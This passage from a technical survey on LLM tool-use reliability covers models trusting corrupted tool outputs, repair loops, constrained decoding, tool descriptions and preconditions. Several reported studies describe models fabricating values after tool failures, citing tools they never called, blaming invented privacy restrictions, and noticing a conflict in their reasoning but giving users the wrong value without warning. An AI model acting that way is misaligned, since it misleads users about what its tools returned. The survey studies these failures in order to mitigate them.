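The rate of ignored results varies by subject. Soni compared 17 of the models, leaving out the two Llama models, using the benchmark's rule-based classifier. This classifier is stricter than the combined verdict because it can miss a correct paraphrase. The median model ignored the result in 12.24% of finance tasks and 0.68% of cybersecurity tasks. Soni suggests one possible explanation, which is that finance questions involve share prices and company valuations, for which a model may have memorised an older figure. The benchmark can't confirm this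 because it records only the answer, not where a competing number came from.

Two small models outside the main ranking, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, never made a valid call in the tasks that required one, but in several cases their answers cited the tool and gave plausible figures. The software that reads the model's calls may have partly contributed to mistral-7b's failures. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell that the result was invented, but a developer can easily find out by checking whether the model made a valid call.

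### Broken calculators in 2024 and 2026

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested models with a broken calculator that gave wrong answers but no error messages. It gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the calculator's output. The calculator had changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign.

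The models' accuracy was up to 47% lower with the broken calculator than with no calculator. A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues then gave the models the easier task of accepting or rejecting the calculator's answer without having to supply the right one. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged roughly 90% or more of the answers correctly, and the larger models rejected most wrong answers even to problems they couldn't solve. Whether models rejected a wrong answer depended more on how different the number looked than on how far off it was. For example, 119 is close to 123, but two of its three digits are different. All the models became much less likely to reject a wrong answer once the correct one was above a million.

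Models have become much better at arithmetic since then, but some still accept a calculator's wrong answers. In the 2026 tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the problems, which included logarithms and powers, on its own. Yet it gave the interpreter's wrong number in 49.1% of the problems it could solve, compared with 7.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 4.7% for Muse Glimmer 30B. The ability to do the arithmetic therefore doesn't explain why some models reject wrong results much more often than others.

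The two studies can't show a trend over time, because their problems and set-ups differ. It may be especially important that the 2024 researchers pasted the calculator's output into the prompt, so the model never made a call. Yang and colleagues compared the two arrangements with six models. The models adopted the wrong number in 40.2% of cases when it came back from a call to the code interpreter, but in only 1.8% when the same output came in the user's message. Older experiments that put a tool's output straight into the prompt may therefore have understated how much models trust a real code interpreter.

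This effect didn't extend to the other tools. Models adopted wrong search results at about the same rate whether they came from a tool (75.4%) or from the user (77.4%). The interpreter comparison also changed more than the stated source of the number. A model that has only a user message has no interpreter to call, so it may be more inclined to work out the sum itself.

### Why models accept wrong values

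The simplest explanation for why models accept a bad result is that nothing in it gives them reason to doubt it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, using tools that never returned a usable value. Some results had the status "error", while others had the status "ok" but the value was missing, garbled, out of date or blacked out. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is fairly old. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support or blamed a made-up restriction, such as a privacy policy.

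With an error status, none of the answers were dishonest under the main prompt. With the status "ok", the share depended on what had happened to the value:

| What the tool returned with status "ok" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A marker saying that the value was redacted | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
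| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |

This is good evidence that an error flag matters, but the test changed two things at once, because the error results also had nothing where the answer should be. The model was most often dishonest when the result contained something to repeat, and repeating garbled characters as if they were a bank balance counted as dishonest. A cleaner test would return the same garbled value twice, once marked "ok" and once marked "error". Sethi and colleagues suggest future work on converting silent failures into marked ones.

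Some models notice that a tool's result conflicts with what they know and accept it anyway, so failing to see the conflict can't be the complete explanation. Yang and colleagues looked at runs in which a model had adopted the interpreter's wrong number. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of these runs and stated the correct value in 64.2%, before giving the user the wrong one. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers with a wrong value included a warning to the user.

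Other models may actually fail to notice the conflict. GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning summaries mentioned one in only 4.1% of such runs, but OpenAI doesn't provide the full reasoning, and the summaries may have left it out.

Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three open-weight models just after the first result. It could tell correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly. The classifier may have been detecting long decimals, which usually result from multiplying a whole number by an arbitrary factor, so this finding doesn't establish that the models internally distinguish right from wrong results. When the researchers pushed the internal activity in the direction associated with corrupted results, the models generally adopted fewer wrong values, but their accuracy often didn't improve much.

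Developers' instructions explain part of the behaviour, since many prompts tell the model to base its answer on the tool's result. When Sethi and colleagues removed this instruction, dishonest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14.1% to 10.2%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. In three other models, adding the instruction raised the share of fabricated answers by 6 to 17 percentage points. Models also fabricate answers without the instruction, so it can't be the main cause. The lack of an explicit way to report failure seems to matter more. When the prompt required a line saying OK or FAILED before the answer, the dishonest share fell to 0.87%.

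Trusting the tool can also be reasonable. Suppose a search tool answers 980 out of 1,000 questions correctly, the model alone would answer 900 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The tool is right and the model wrong on 98 questions, the model is right and the tool wrong on 18, and both are wrong on 2. So when the two disagree, the tool is right about 83% of the time (98 out of 118). Following the tool is therefore sensible, but it lowers a model's score on a benchmark that corrupts the tool's output in every run.

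The models' behaviour partly fits this account. In the search test, they adopted wrong answers more often for facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge is most likely to be out of date. But the override rate was above one half even for facts that never change. The account also does not justify accepting "11" as a chancellor's name, or failing to repeat a call that uses almost no resources.

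The last explanation, which is plausible but still a conjecture, is that training has taught models to defer to tools. If the tools in training nearly always work, a model is rewarded for using whatever they return and gains little from checking. Soni's results give this some indirect support. Qwen2.5-72B never made the needless calls that were so common with Llama-3.1-70B, a model of almost the same size. Habits of tool use evidently depend on how a developer trains a model, though making needless calls is a different habit from believing a wrong result.

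To test directly where this habit comes from, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with tools that always work and one with tools that sometimes return wrong values. In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues gave three finished models extra training that rewarded correct answers under both good and corrupted search results. Adoption of corrupted results fell slightly in one model and rose slightly in the other two. This shows that the habit is hard to remove with a modest amount of extra training, but it doesn't show where the habit came from.

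## Why do repair loops make code run without improving the reasoning?

Models handle error messages much better than wrong values that look normal, so developers often design recovery around those messages. A repair loop returns an error message to the model, asks for a corrected call or program, and runs the correction. This usually raises the share of correct answers, but in most published measurements nearly all of the gain comes from programs that used to crash and now run. The answers they return are about as likely to be wrong as answers were before.

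### The Rectification stage of CREATOR

*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and clear example of a repair loop. In its system, ChatGPT solves a problem in four stages. In the creation stage, it writes a general function, such as one that solves three equations in three unknowns. In the decision stage, it writes the code that calls this function with the numbers from the question. In the execution stage, a code interpreter runs both parts together. The last stage, Rectification, is the repair loop. The paper's charts label it "Rectify-N", where N is the maximum number of rounds.

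The loop begins only if the interpreter reports an error. The software then sends the model the question, the program, the traceback and examples of other corrections. The model writes a short explanation of the error and a complete new program, which the interpreter runs. If a program runs without an error, the software takes whatever that program printed as the final answer.

Suppose the hotel agent's program leaves out the second night and also misspells the variable "price" as "pirce". The interpreter stops and reports that "pirce" is not defined. The model corrects the spelling, the program prints 131.25, and the loop ends with half of the true total of €262.50. If the spelling had been right from the start, the program would have printed the same wrong number without triggering the repair loop.

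The model could detect the missing night while it rewrites the program, since the question is in its context. The prompt calls for a correct answer, not merely code that runs, and lets the model replace the whole tool. But the published example of a correction only adds a missing import of Python's mathematics library to a program that crashed without it. The model also gets this prompt only after a crash, so it revisits a wrong formula only if something else in the program causes one.

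### Splitting accuracy in two

The effect is easier to see with two separate figures. The execution rate is the share of problems for which the generated code runs and returns an answer. Accuracy given execution is the share of those answers that are correct. If a problem without an answer counts as wrong, overall accuracy is the product of the two:

accuracy = execution rate × accuracy given execution

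For example, if 90 of 100 programs run and 72 of those give the right answer, accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. If a repair loop gets the other ten to run and eight of them are right, accuracy rises to 80%. Accuracy among the programs that run is 80% both before and after the repairs.

Qian and colleagues also added their loop to program-of-thought prompting, a simpler method in which the model writes a single program for each problem. They tested it on TabMWP, a set of school mathematics questions about tables, and on Creation Challenge, their own set of 2,000 unusual problems. Some prompts asked the model to reason in words before writing code (chain of thought). Each cell below gives the figure without the loop, then with it.

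| Problems and prompt | Execution rate | Accuracy | Accuracy given execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP, chain of thought | 91.2% → 100% | 80.0% → 87.3% | 87.7% → 87.3% |
| TabMWP, code only | 98.5% → 99.7% | 80.6% → 81.2% | 81.8% → 81.4% |
| Creation Challenge, chain of thought | 95.7% → 98.9% | 60.7% → 62.0% | 63.4% → 62.7% |
| Creation Challenge, code only | 93.5% → 98.3% | 59.2% → 61.1% | 63.3% → 62.2% |

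The last column, which isn't in the paper, is accuracy divided by execution rate. This calculation assumes that the researchers counted every unanswered problem as wrong.

In all four rows, accuracy rose but accuracy given execution fell slightly. The higher execution rate therefore accounts for the whole gain, including the 7.3 points on TabMWP with chain of thought.

Accuracy among programs that run can stay flat even if the repairs involve new reasoning, because the loop also adds problems whose programs first crashed, and those problems may be harder. If every program that ran the first time kept its answer, the loop produced answers for another 8.8% of the TabMWP problems in the chain-of-thought condition. About 83% of those answers were right, which is close to the rate for the other problems. On Creation Challenge, only about 40% of the new answers were right, compared with 63% of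 the others, so crashes there more often came with other errors that remained after the model fixed the crash. These estimates are rough because they rest on small differences and the two conditions may come from separate runs.

Qian and colleagues instead take the success of the stage as evidence that the model can recognise and correct its misconceptions. Their strongest evidence comes from MATH, a set of competition problems, where the loop raised accuracy from 49.8% to 53.9% with code only and from 46.5% to 51.2% with chain of thought. They give no execution rates for MATH, so readers can't tell whether these gains came from better ideas or from simple fixes such as adding missing imports.

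A crash can result from faulty reasoning. If a program tries to take the square root of a negative number, the cause may be a wrong equation, and a model that investigates the error may correct the equation too. Such corrections are probably more common in competition mathematics than in questions about tables. Measuring how often they occur would require sorting repairs by whether they changed the method or only the code.

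Other parts of CREATOR did make the returned answers more accurate. On TabMWP with chain of thought, the full system solved 94.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 87.3% for program-of-thought prompting with the same repair loop. Both had an execution rate of 100%, so the gain came entirely from more accurate answers. The answers improved because the model wrote a general function before working with the specific numbers.

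Hints helped even more. On Creation Challenge, CREATOR's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 75.7% when the model received hints from a reference solution about the tool's purpose, inputs and outputs. Its execution rate was about 99% with and without the hints. There is no reference solution in ordinary use, but the result suggests that the model mostly lacked information about the problem, which a traceback doesn't contain.

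### The same pattern in formal logic

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy given execution directly in *Logic-LM*, whereas for CREATOR it has to be calculated by division. In their system, a model translates a logic problem from English into formal statements, and a solver, a program that works out what follows from such statements, finds the answer. If the solver can't process the statements, the software sends the error message to the model, which revises them.

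They tested the loop on five sets of problems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In five of the ten combinations, the execution rate was below 99% at the start, which left the loop something to repair:

| Problems and model | Execution rate | Accuracy given execution |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, GPT-3.5 | 66.7% → 84.3% | 61.8% → 64.3% |
| FOLIO, GPT-4 | 79.9% → 85.8% | 80.4% → 79.9% |
| AR-LSAT, GPT-3.5 | 11.3% → 21.8% | 57.7% → 60.3% |
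| AR-LSAT, GPT-4 | 32.6% → 39.8% | 60.0% → 58.8% |
| ProofWriter, GPT-3.5 | 87.3% → 95.6% | 73.6% → 74.1% |

FOLIO contains logic problems written by experts, AR-LSAT contains questions from the American law school admission test, and ProofWriter contains artificial deduction problems. The execution rate rose by an average of 5 points across all ten combinations, while accuracy on the problems whose code ran rose by an average of 0.4 points.

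The small rises with GPT-3.5 mean that the repaired translations were at least as good as those that ran on the first try. On FOLIO they were better, and about 74% led to the right answer. This fits the idea that many of the failures were grammar errors in otherwise sound translations. It gives little reason to think that the loop corrected misunderstandings, because the model never revised a translation that the solver had accepted on the first try.

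Pan and colleagues found that after several rounds, the execution rate on FOLIO kept rising but accuracy levelled off. They explain that the solver's messages help the model turn invalid statements into valid ones, but a valid statement can still misrepresent the problem. They suggested adding a separate component to judge whether a translation is accurate.

A repair can also make the meaning worse. *LOGIC-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024) gives an example from FOLIO that includes the sentence "No young person teaches". The model's first translation of the problem contained a syntax error. Its revision was valid but stated that all young people teach. The solver reported no error, so the original loop would have accepted the revision.

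Kirtania and colleagues therefore added a step in which the model compares the old and new translations with the English text. If the new one isn't closer in meaning, the system keeps the old one. They also gave the model the problem statement during the repair, instead of the examples that Pan and colleagues used. Ordinary repair loops mainly raise the execution rate, but with GPT-4 on FOLIO this method raised it only from 85.8% to 86.7%, while accuracy among the translations that executed rose from 79.9% to 85.8%.

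The evidence for the comparison step is thin. FOLIO has 204 test problems, so the gain in overall accuracy from 78.9% to 84.8% is only 12 problems. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 didn't improve. The baseline figures for FOLIO are also identical to those Pan and colleagues published, so the comparison step and the new repair prompt probably both contributed to the gain.

### Which coding errors a loop repairs

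Later programming studies suggest the same, although they disagree about how easy runtime errors are to fix. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) tested four models on the 32 of 450 LeetCode programming problems that models failed most often. Each model had up to ten attempts at each problem, in Python and in Java, and received a message about the failure after each failed attempt.

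Some programs didn't compile, meaning that the software couldn't translate them into a form the computer can run. Others crashed while running, gave a wrong answer, or exceeded a limit on time or memory. The table gives the number of failures of each type and how many the next attempt fixed:

| Failure | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | none occurred | 15 of 17 (88%) |
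| Crashed while running | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Wrong answer | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
| Too slow | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |
| Too much memory | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Wrong answers and slow programs made up about 95% of the failures, so the errors that the models fixed most easily were rare. The low figure for Java crashes comes largely from GPT-4.1-mini, which had ten of the 17 crashes and fixed none.

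The definition of "fixed" exaggerates the contrast. Zhang and Kothari count a failure as fixed if the next attempt passes more test cases. A program that doesn't compile passes none, so a revision that compiles and passes one test counts as a fix. A program with a wrong answer may already pass 98% of the tests, and its revision has to do better than that. On one Java problem, for example, all ten of DeepSeek-R1's attempts were too slow, even though each passed more than 99.5% of the tests.

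*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) uses a stricter standard and a much larger sample, 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust. For programs that went through a feedback loop, it records whether the error remained, the error was gone but the program still failed its tests, or the program passed every test.

Missing-import errors were gone after feedback in about 80% of cases, but only 12.4% of the programs passed all their tests. For undeclared variables, the error was gone in 76% of cases and 5.3% of the programs passed. Nogueira and colleagues write that feedback reliably resolves errors like missing imports, but most of the programs were still wrong after the error was gone.

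Crashes were harder to repair. For each of the eight common types the study distinguishes, 62% to 76% of the programs still failed to compile or crashed after feedback. Of those that ran, only 10% to 28% passed every test, depending on the type of error. The programs that ran but failed a test would have become silent failures in a task where each program ran once and the user received whatever it printed.

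This result is much worse than Zhang and Kothari's figure of 83% for runtime errors in Python. The different definitions explain part of the gap. The languages also differ, and most of the models in the larger study are small or fairly old. That study also left out programs whose only fault was a wrong answer, so it can't show whether crashes are easier to repair than logic errors.

The larger study also explains why a repair loop may never start. If a calculation produces a number too large for its data type, Rust stops the program in the mode the researchers used, while C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number. These overflows accounted for 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but only 4% to 5% in the other three languages. In those languages, the same mistake in the same formula can therefore produce a plausible wrong answer, with no error message to start a repair loop.

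### Better answers with weaker reasoning

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) examine whether a model's reasoning is sound when it calls a code interpreter correctly and every program runs. A loop that repaired every crash would create the same conditions. The computational linguistics conference ACL accepted the paper for 2026.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them. A typical problem is to find the smallest value that an expression can take. With a code interpreter, a model can try many inputs and report the smallest result it finds. This often gives the right answer, but it doesn't prove that no smaller value exists. The researchers call the habit of replacing an argument with such a search "tool-induced myopia".

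To measure it, they compared each model's solutions with and without the interpreter, using only problems with correct final answers. GPT-5 acted as the judge and chose the solution with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy or calculation. These are the results for four of the models and the average of all seven:

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Judge preferred the solution with the tool |
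|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| Average of seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 47.6% |

On average, the tool raised accuracy by 5.5 points but slightly lowered the judged quality of the reasoning. Solutions written with the tool also left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2% without it.

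The summary by Megagon Labs, where the researchers work, makes the effect look larger by combining figures from different models. It reports that accuracy rose by up to 19.3 points with tools and that solutions without tools won up to 41.5% more often. The accuracy gain is from o4-mini, whose reasoning the judge found marginally better with the tool, while the 41.5% is from GPT-4.1-mini, which became less accurate with it. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 gained the most accuracy and were the only two models whose solutions the judge preferred with the tool.

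A separate model that scored individual steps rated both of them lower with the tool, with Claude Opus 4's score falling from 77.9% to 57.8%. But Fatahi Bayat and colleagues caution that such scorers are unreliable on the long solutions of reasoning models. They also found that the judged quality of the reasoning fell as the number of tool calls rose. The comparison doesn't control for difficulty, so this may partly be because harder problems take more calls.

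With the interpreter, most models made fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra and more in logic and assumptions. This is what one would expect if the tool does the calculation but the model still chooses what to calculate. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) report a compatible result in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, where they asked reasoning models to predict the output of programs. They sorted the models' mistakes into nine categories and tested tool support on one of them, computation errors, where it corrected 58% of the mistakes. They didn't test tool support on the other eight, which include misreading the input and skipping a statement. A calculator is less useful for those, because a model that has misread the input will probably pass the wrong numbers to the calculator.

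Weak reasoning behind a right answer may not matter to someone who only needs the number. It matters more if the user has to rely on the explanation, or if a search over examples would miss the exception in the next problem. An instruction to the model can reduce the problem. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to ordinary tool-assisted ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

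### Feedback that tests the answer

A loop can correct the reasoning when the feedback depends on whether the answer is right. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed research on self-correction up to 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that models can usually improve an answer if they receive reliable feedback. Producing that feedback is the hard part. For general tasks, the review found no convincing demonstration that a model could improve its answers when prompted to criticize them.

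Kamoi and colleagues found flaws in the tests behind several earlier reports of success. Some studies used the correct answer to decide when to attempt a correction. RCI Prompting, for example, left an answer alone if it was already right, so the loop could never make a correct answer wrong. In real use, nobody would know which answers to leave alone. Other studies started with a poor prompt, which left obvious room for improvement.

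Self-correction did work in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the Game of 24, finding a way to combine four numbers to make 24 may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. A model can also check a list of politicians born in New York one name at a time. The review's negative finding is less certain for current reasoning models, most of which are newer than the review and may be better at critiquing their own work.

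Kamoi and colleagues count code interpreters among the reliable sources of feedback. This is compatible with the results for CREATOR, although the two seem to conflict, because what an interpreter reliably shows on its own is whether a program runs. That is enough to fix a missing import, but exposing a wrong formula requires an input for which the right output is known.

In Zhang and Kothari's loop, when a program gives a wrong answer, the model receives the input, the expected output and the program's actual output. With this feedback, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, fixed 52% to 60% of their wrong answers. The other two, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, fixed 24% to 31% and mostly stopped improving after one or two rounds. So the same feedback can lead to a better method in one model but not in another.

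In one problem, o4-mini had to find the lowest-cost way to make all the numbers in a list equal. Its first program considered only a few target values and gave a cost of 122 instead of 118. After seeing this failure, the model added more candidates. The second program gave 144 instead of 90 on another list, so the model widened the search again, and the third version passed every test. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the program considers enough candidates. Still, the failed cases led the model to change its method. A traceback couldn't have done this because neither program had crashed.

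The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Zhang and Kothari chose problems that models had failed on the first attempt, and the models would solve some of these on a fresh attempt by luck. A comparison in which the models got ten new attempts without feedback would separate the effect of feedback from luck.

Tests also give feedback only on the mistakes they expose. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) examines repairs that programs need after an update to Python, Node.js or the SQLite database changes how a function behaves. It covers 73 such tasks, each with a large set of possible repairs. A check that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the notes describing the update, cut this to 6.5%. Inputs that a language model wrote, three per task, let through 7.0%. The repairs in the main experiments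 were combined from documented code fragments rather than written freely by a model, so the percentages measure the quality of the tests, not how often models make these mistakes.

During a real booking, nobody knows the right total in advance, so an agent needs other ways to detect a wrong result. But a developer can test the price calculation beforehand with invented stays. A test with a one-night stay wouldn't reveal the error in the program that doesn't multiply by the number of nights, because the price would still be right. A test with two nights at ¥10,000 per night and a rate of €0.006 per yen should return €120. The program returns €60, which gives the model a reason to check the formula.

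## Which errors can be prevented before the call is sent?

Because the application runs each call for the model, software can check the request first and change or block it, whereas a repair loop begins only after a call has failed. These checks help more when the error is visible in the request itself.

### Mistakes in the call

Software can reject a call to an invented tool by looking up the name in the list of tools, but this check doesn't catch a real tool that is unsuitable for the task, because that tool is on the list. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle tool errors, separates these two mistakes. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes seven types of mistake but has no type for choosing a real but unsuitable tool. If a model searches patents by title when it should use a similar tool that searches by title and date, *ToolScan* counts the mistake as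 too few calls, because the model never makes the right call.

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction for arguments. In one example, the user asks for search suggestions for Australia, and the tool accepts only abbreviations such as AU. The call fails if the model sends "Australia", but if it sends "US", the call runs and returns suggestions for the wrong country.

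The hotel agent could make all of these mistakes:

| Mistake | Example | Does it show when software compares the call with the tool list and schema? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool | Calls a yen converter that doesn't exist | Yes |
| Unsuitable tool | Calls a service for last year's exchange rates | No |
| Wrong argument name | Sends "number_of_nights" instead of "nights" | Yes |
| Wrong type | Sends the word "two" instead of a number | Yes |
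| Wrong value | Asks for 12 May instead of 12 June | Only if the schema rules the value out |
| Missing argument | Leaves out the number of guests | Only if the argument is compulsory |
| Missing call | Books without looking up the price | No |
| Repeated call | Sends the same booking twice | No |
| Inputs that don't exist yet | Books with an offer code before any search has returned one | No |

To catch the last three, software also needs a record of earlier calls and results.

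Making too few calls was the most common error in *ToolScan*, which has 150 queries and covers mostly older models. GPT-4 scored 0.84 on this error and at least 0.93 on every other type. A score of 1.00 means no errors of that type.

In the main test of ten models on *CostBench*, a travel-planning benchmark by Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), 1,093 of the 1,142 failed calls (about 96%) used inputs that didn't exist yet. The other 49 had a wrong tool name or badly formed arguments. Each of the benchmark's simulated tools needs the output of an earlier one, and a typical mistake is to apply the second filter to a list of destinations before applying the first.

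The benchmark's design partly explains this, since a chain of dependent tools gives a model many chances to call one too early. Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 made about 90% of these premature calls. GPT-5 made one and Gemini 2.5 Pro made none, so this mistake may already be rare in strong models, at least on tasks of about five steps.

Models recover less well from a wrong argument value than from a wrong tool. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, inserted one mistaken call into a run and let the model continue. Across nine models, the share of completed tasks fell by about 5 points on average after a wrong tool and 12 points after a wrong argument value. GPT-4o lost only about 2 points in either case. Size didn't help much with wrong values. Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.6 points and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0.

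### Constrained decoding

A model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. In constrained decoding, software works out which tokens could continue a valid call and gives all the others a probability of zero. This is called token masking. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probabilities are:

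p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A), if t is in A

p′(t) = 0, if t is not in A

The software has to know what can come next at every point in the call. One common method converts the schema into a text pattern and then into a finite-state machine, which records what may follow each part of a valid call. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) includes this method in its tests.

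Suppose the exchange-rate service accepts only the currency codes USD and JPY, and treat each code as one token. The model assigns a probability of 50% to "yen", 30% to "USD" and 20% to "JPY". The mask removes "yen", which leaves USD with 60% and JPY with 40%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the agent asks for the dollar rate instead of the yen rate, and no error message reveals the mistake because the call is valid. Without the mask, the model would have written "yen" and received an error message that it could probably have acted on.

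Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a call but not its meaning. It prevents invented tools, wrong argument names, wrong types and bad formatting, provided that the schema rules them out. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples from diffusion models, which don't write strictly from left to right. The constraint fixed a misspelt argument name and a call to a tool that wasn't on the list, but not a wrong value that the schema permitted or a missing optional argument that the model should have filled in.

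*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the mask on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares a model's calls with the expected ones without running them. For Qwen3-8B, the mask raised the share of calls in a valid format by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote every call in a valid format, and the mask didn't change their accuracy.

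The mask is easy to add, but it can remove a correct answer. If the software allows only the names of tools, the model can't answer that no tool is suitable. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) examines this problem. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), masking raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another, it cut Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because it pushed the model to name a tool when none was appropriate. Adding "no tool" to the permitted answers is an obvious precaution.

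A mask can also block tool calls. Developers often want the final answer in a fixed format so that other software can read it. According to *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the mask for that format can exclude the tokens that a model needs to write a tool call. The model then gives a well-formed answer without calling a tool, and the developer gets no warning. A hotel agent might then fill in the price from memory.

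### Better tool descriptions

Since a schema can't tell the model which permitted value is right, the description has to. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, the researchers had GPT-4 write complete documentation for 551 tools and then removed parts of it. These are the shares of 212 tasks that the models completed:

| Documentation | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
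| Complete | 64.9% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| No descriptions of arguments | 63.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| No descriptions of what tools do | 62.8% | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| Neither | 62.4% | 56.9% | 55.1% |

The losses are modest, and 2 points is only about four tasks. The models could still see the tool and argument names, and a clear name often shows what a tool does. It is harder to guess from an argument's name whether a date should start with the day or the month, which may be why missing argument descriptions did more harm on average.

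False documentation does much more damage than missing documentation. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* tested six changes to tool documentation, with 600 runs per model for each. When the documentation gave the wrong type for an argument, between 20.5% and 24.0% of runs contained a value that violated the tool's real specification. The other five changes, which included removing descriptions and replacing them with irrelevant ones, produced this error in at most 4.5% of runs. GPT-4o-mini's task accuracy was 86.5% when descriptions of required arguments were missing, but 67.8% when a type was wrong. A developer with time for only one improvement should therefore correct outdated entries rather than add new ones.

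Models never invented argument names in more than 3.7% of runs, and the documentation had little effect on how often they did. Xiong, Huang and colleagues attribute these errors to the models themselves and recommend further training. Constrained decoding is a simpler remedy because its mask prevents the model from writing an unlisted name.

No description can supply a detail the user left out. When the researchers deleted one detail from the user's request, between 42% and 59% of runs contained a value that didn't fit the original task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes the same behavior in another benchmark, where models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking. The hotel agent should ask for a missing check-in date, and the developer can instruct it to do so.

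Good descriptions cost some writing and upkeep, and they make every request longer.

### Shorter lists of tools

Giving a model fewer tools reduces its chances of picking the wrong one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* concludes from earlier benchmarks that failures increase with the size and variety of the tool set, but it gives no measurements of that increase. It's therefore unclear how fast wrong-tool errors grow as tools are added, or whether 20 tools are already too many for a current model.

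There is better evidence that choosing between tools is a problem in itself. In *AutoFeedback*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) sorted the mistakes several models made on four sets of tasks and found that the main one was calling the wrong tool from the list. In *ToolScan*, models did worse in environments where the tools had similar names, but that comparison used only ten queries per environment, and the environments also differed in other ways.

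Merging tools that have similar names and do almost the same thing might keep models from choosing the wrong one. For example, a single patent search by title with an optional date could replace separate searches by title and by title and date. But Kokane and colleagues also found that models tend to ignore optional arguments, so merging the tools might only replace wrong tool choices with missing arguments.

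For large catalogues, developers usually add a retrieval step, in which a search program picks a few tools that seem relevant and the model sees only those. The search itself can fail. Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ToolWeaver*, compare methods of searching nearly 47,000 tools. One measure scores, from 0 to 100, how well the top-ranked tool fits the request:

| Search method | Simplest group of queries | Hardest group of queries |
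|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 22.8 | 10.0 |
| Dedicated retrieval model (ToolRetriever) | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Language model that writes the tool's identifier (ToolGen) | 87.7 | 79.0 |

If the search leaves out a tool that the agent needs, even a perfect model can't call it. In Fang and colleagues' own test, the dedicated retrieval model scored 75.9 on the simplest group and 28.0 on the hardest. Showing the agent ten tools instead of one makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also brings back some of the wrong ones.

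### Preconditions

None of these measures stops the agent from booking before it knows the price. A precondition can, because it is a test that must come out true before the software allows a call. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) combine preconditions with checks on results in *ToolGate*. They borrow their notation from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for reasoning about whether programs are correct:

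{P} t {Q}

Here *t* is the tool, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition, a test that the result must pass. The software keeps a record S of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. At the start, S contains only what the user said. When the model wants to use a tool, a search program finds up to ten candidates and ranks them by how well they fit. The software then drops every candidate whose precondition is false and rescales the scores of the rest:

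p\*(t) = p(t) × [P is true in S] / (sum of the same product over all candidates)

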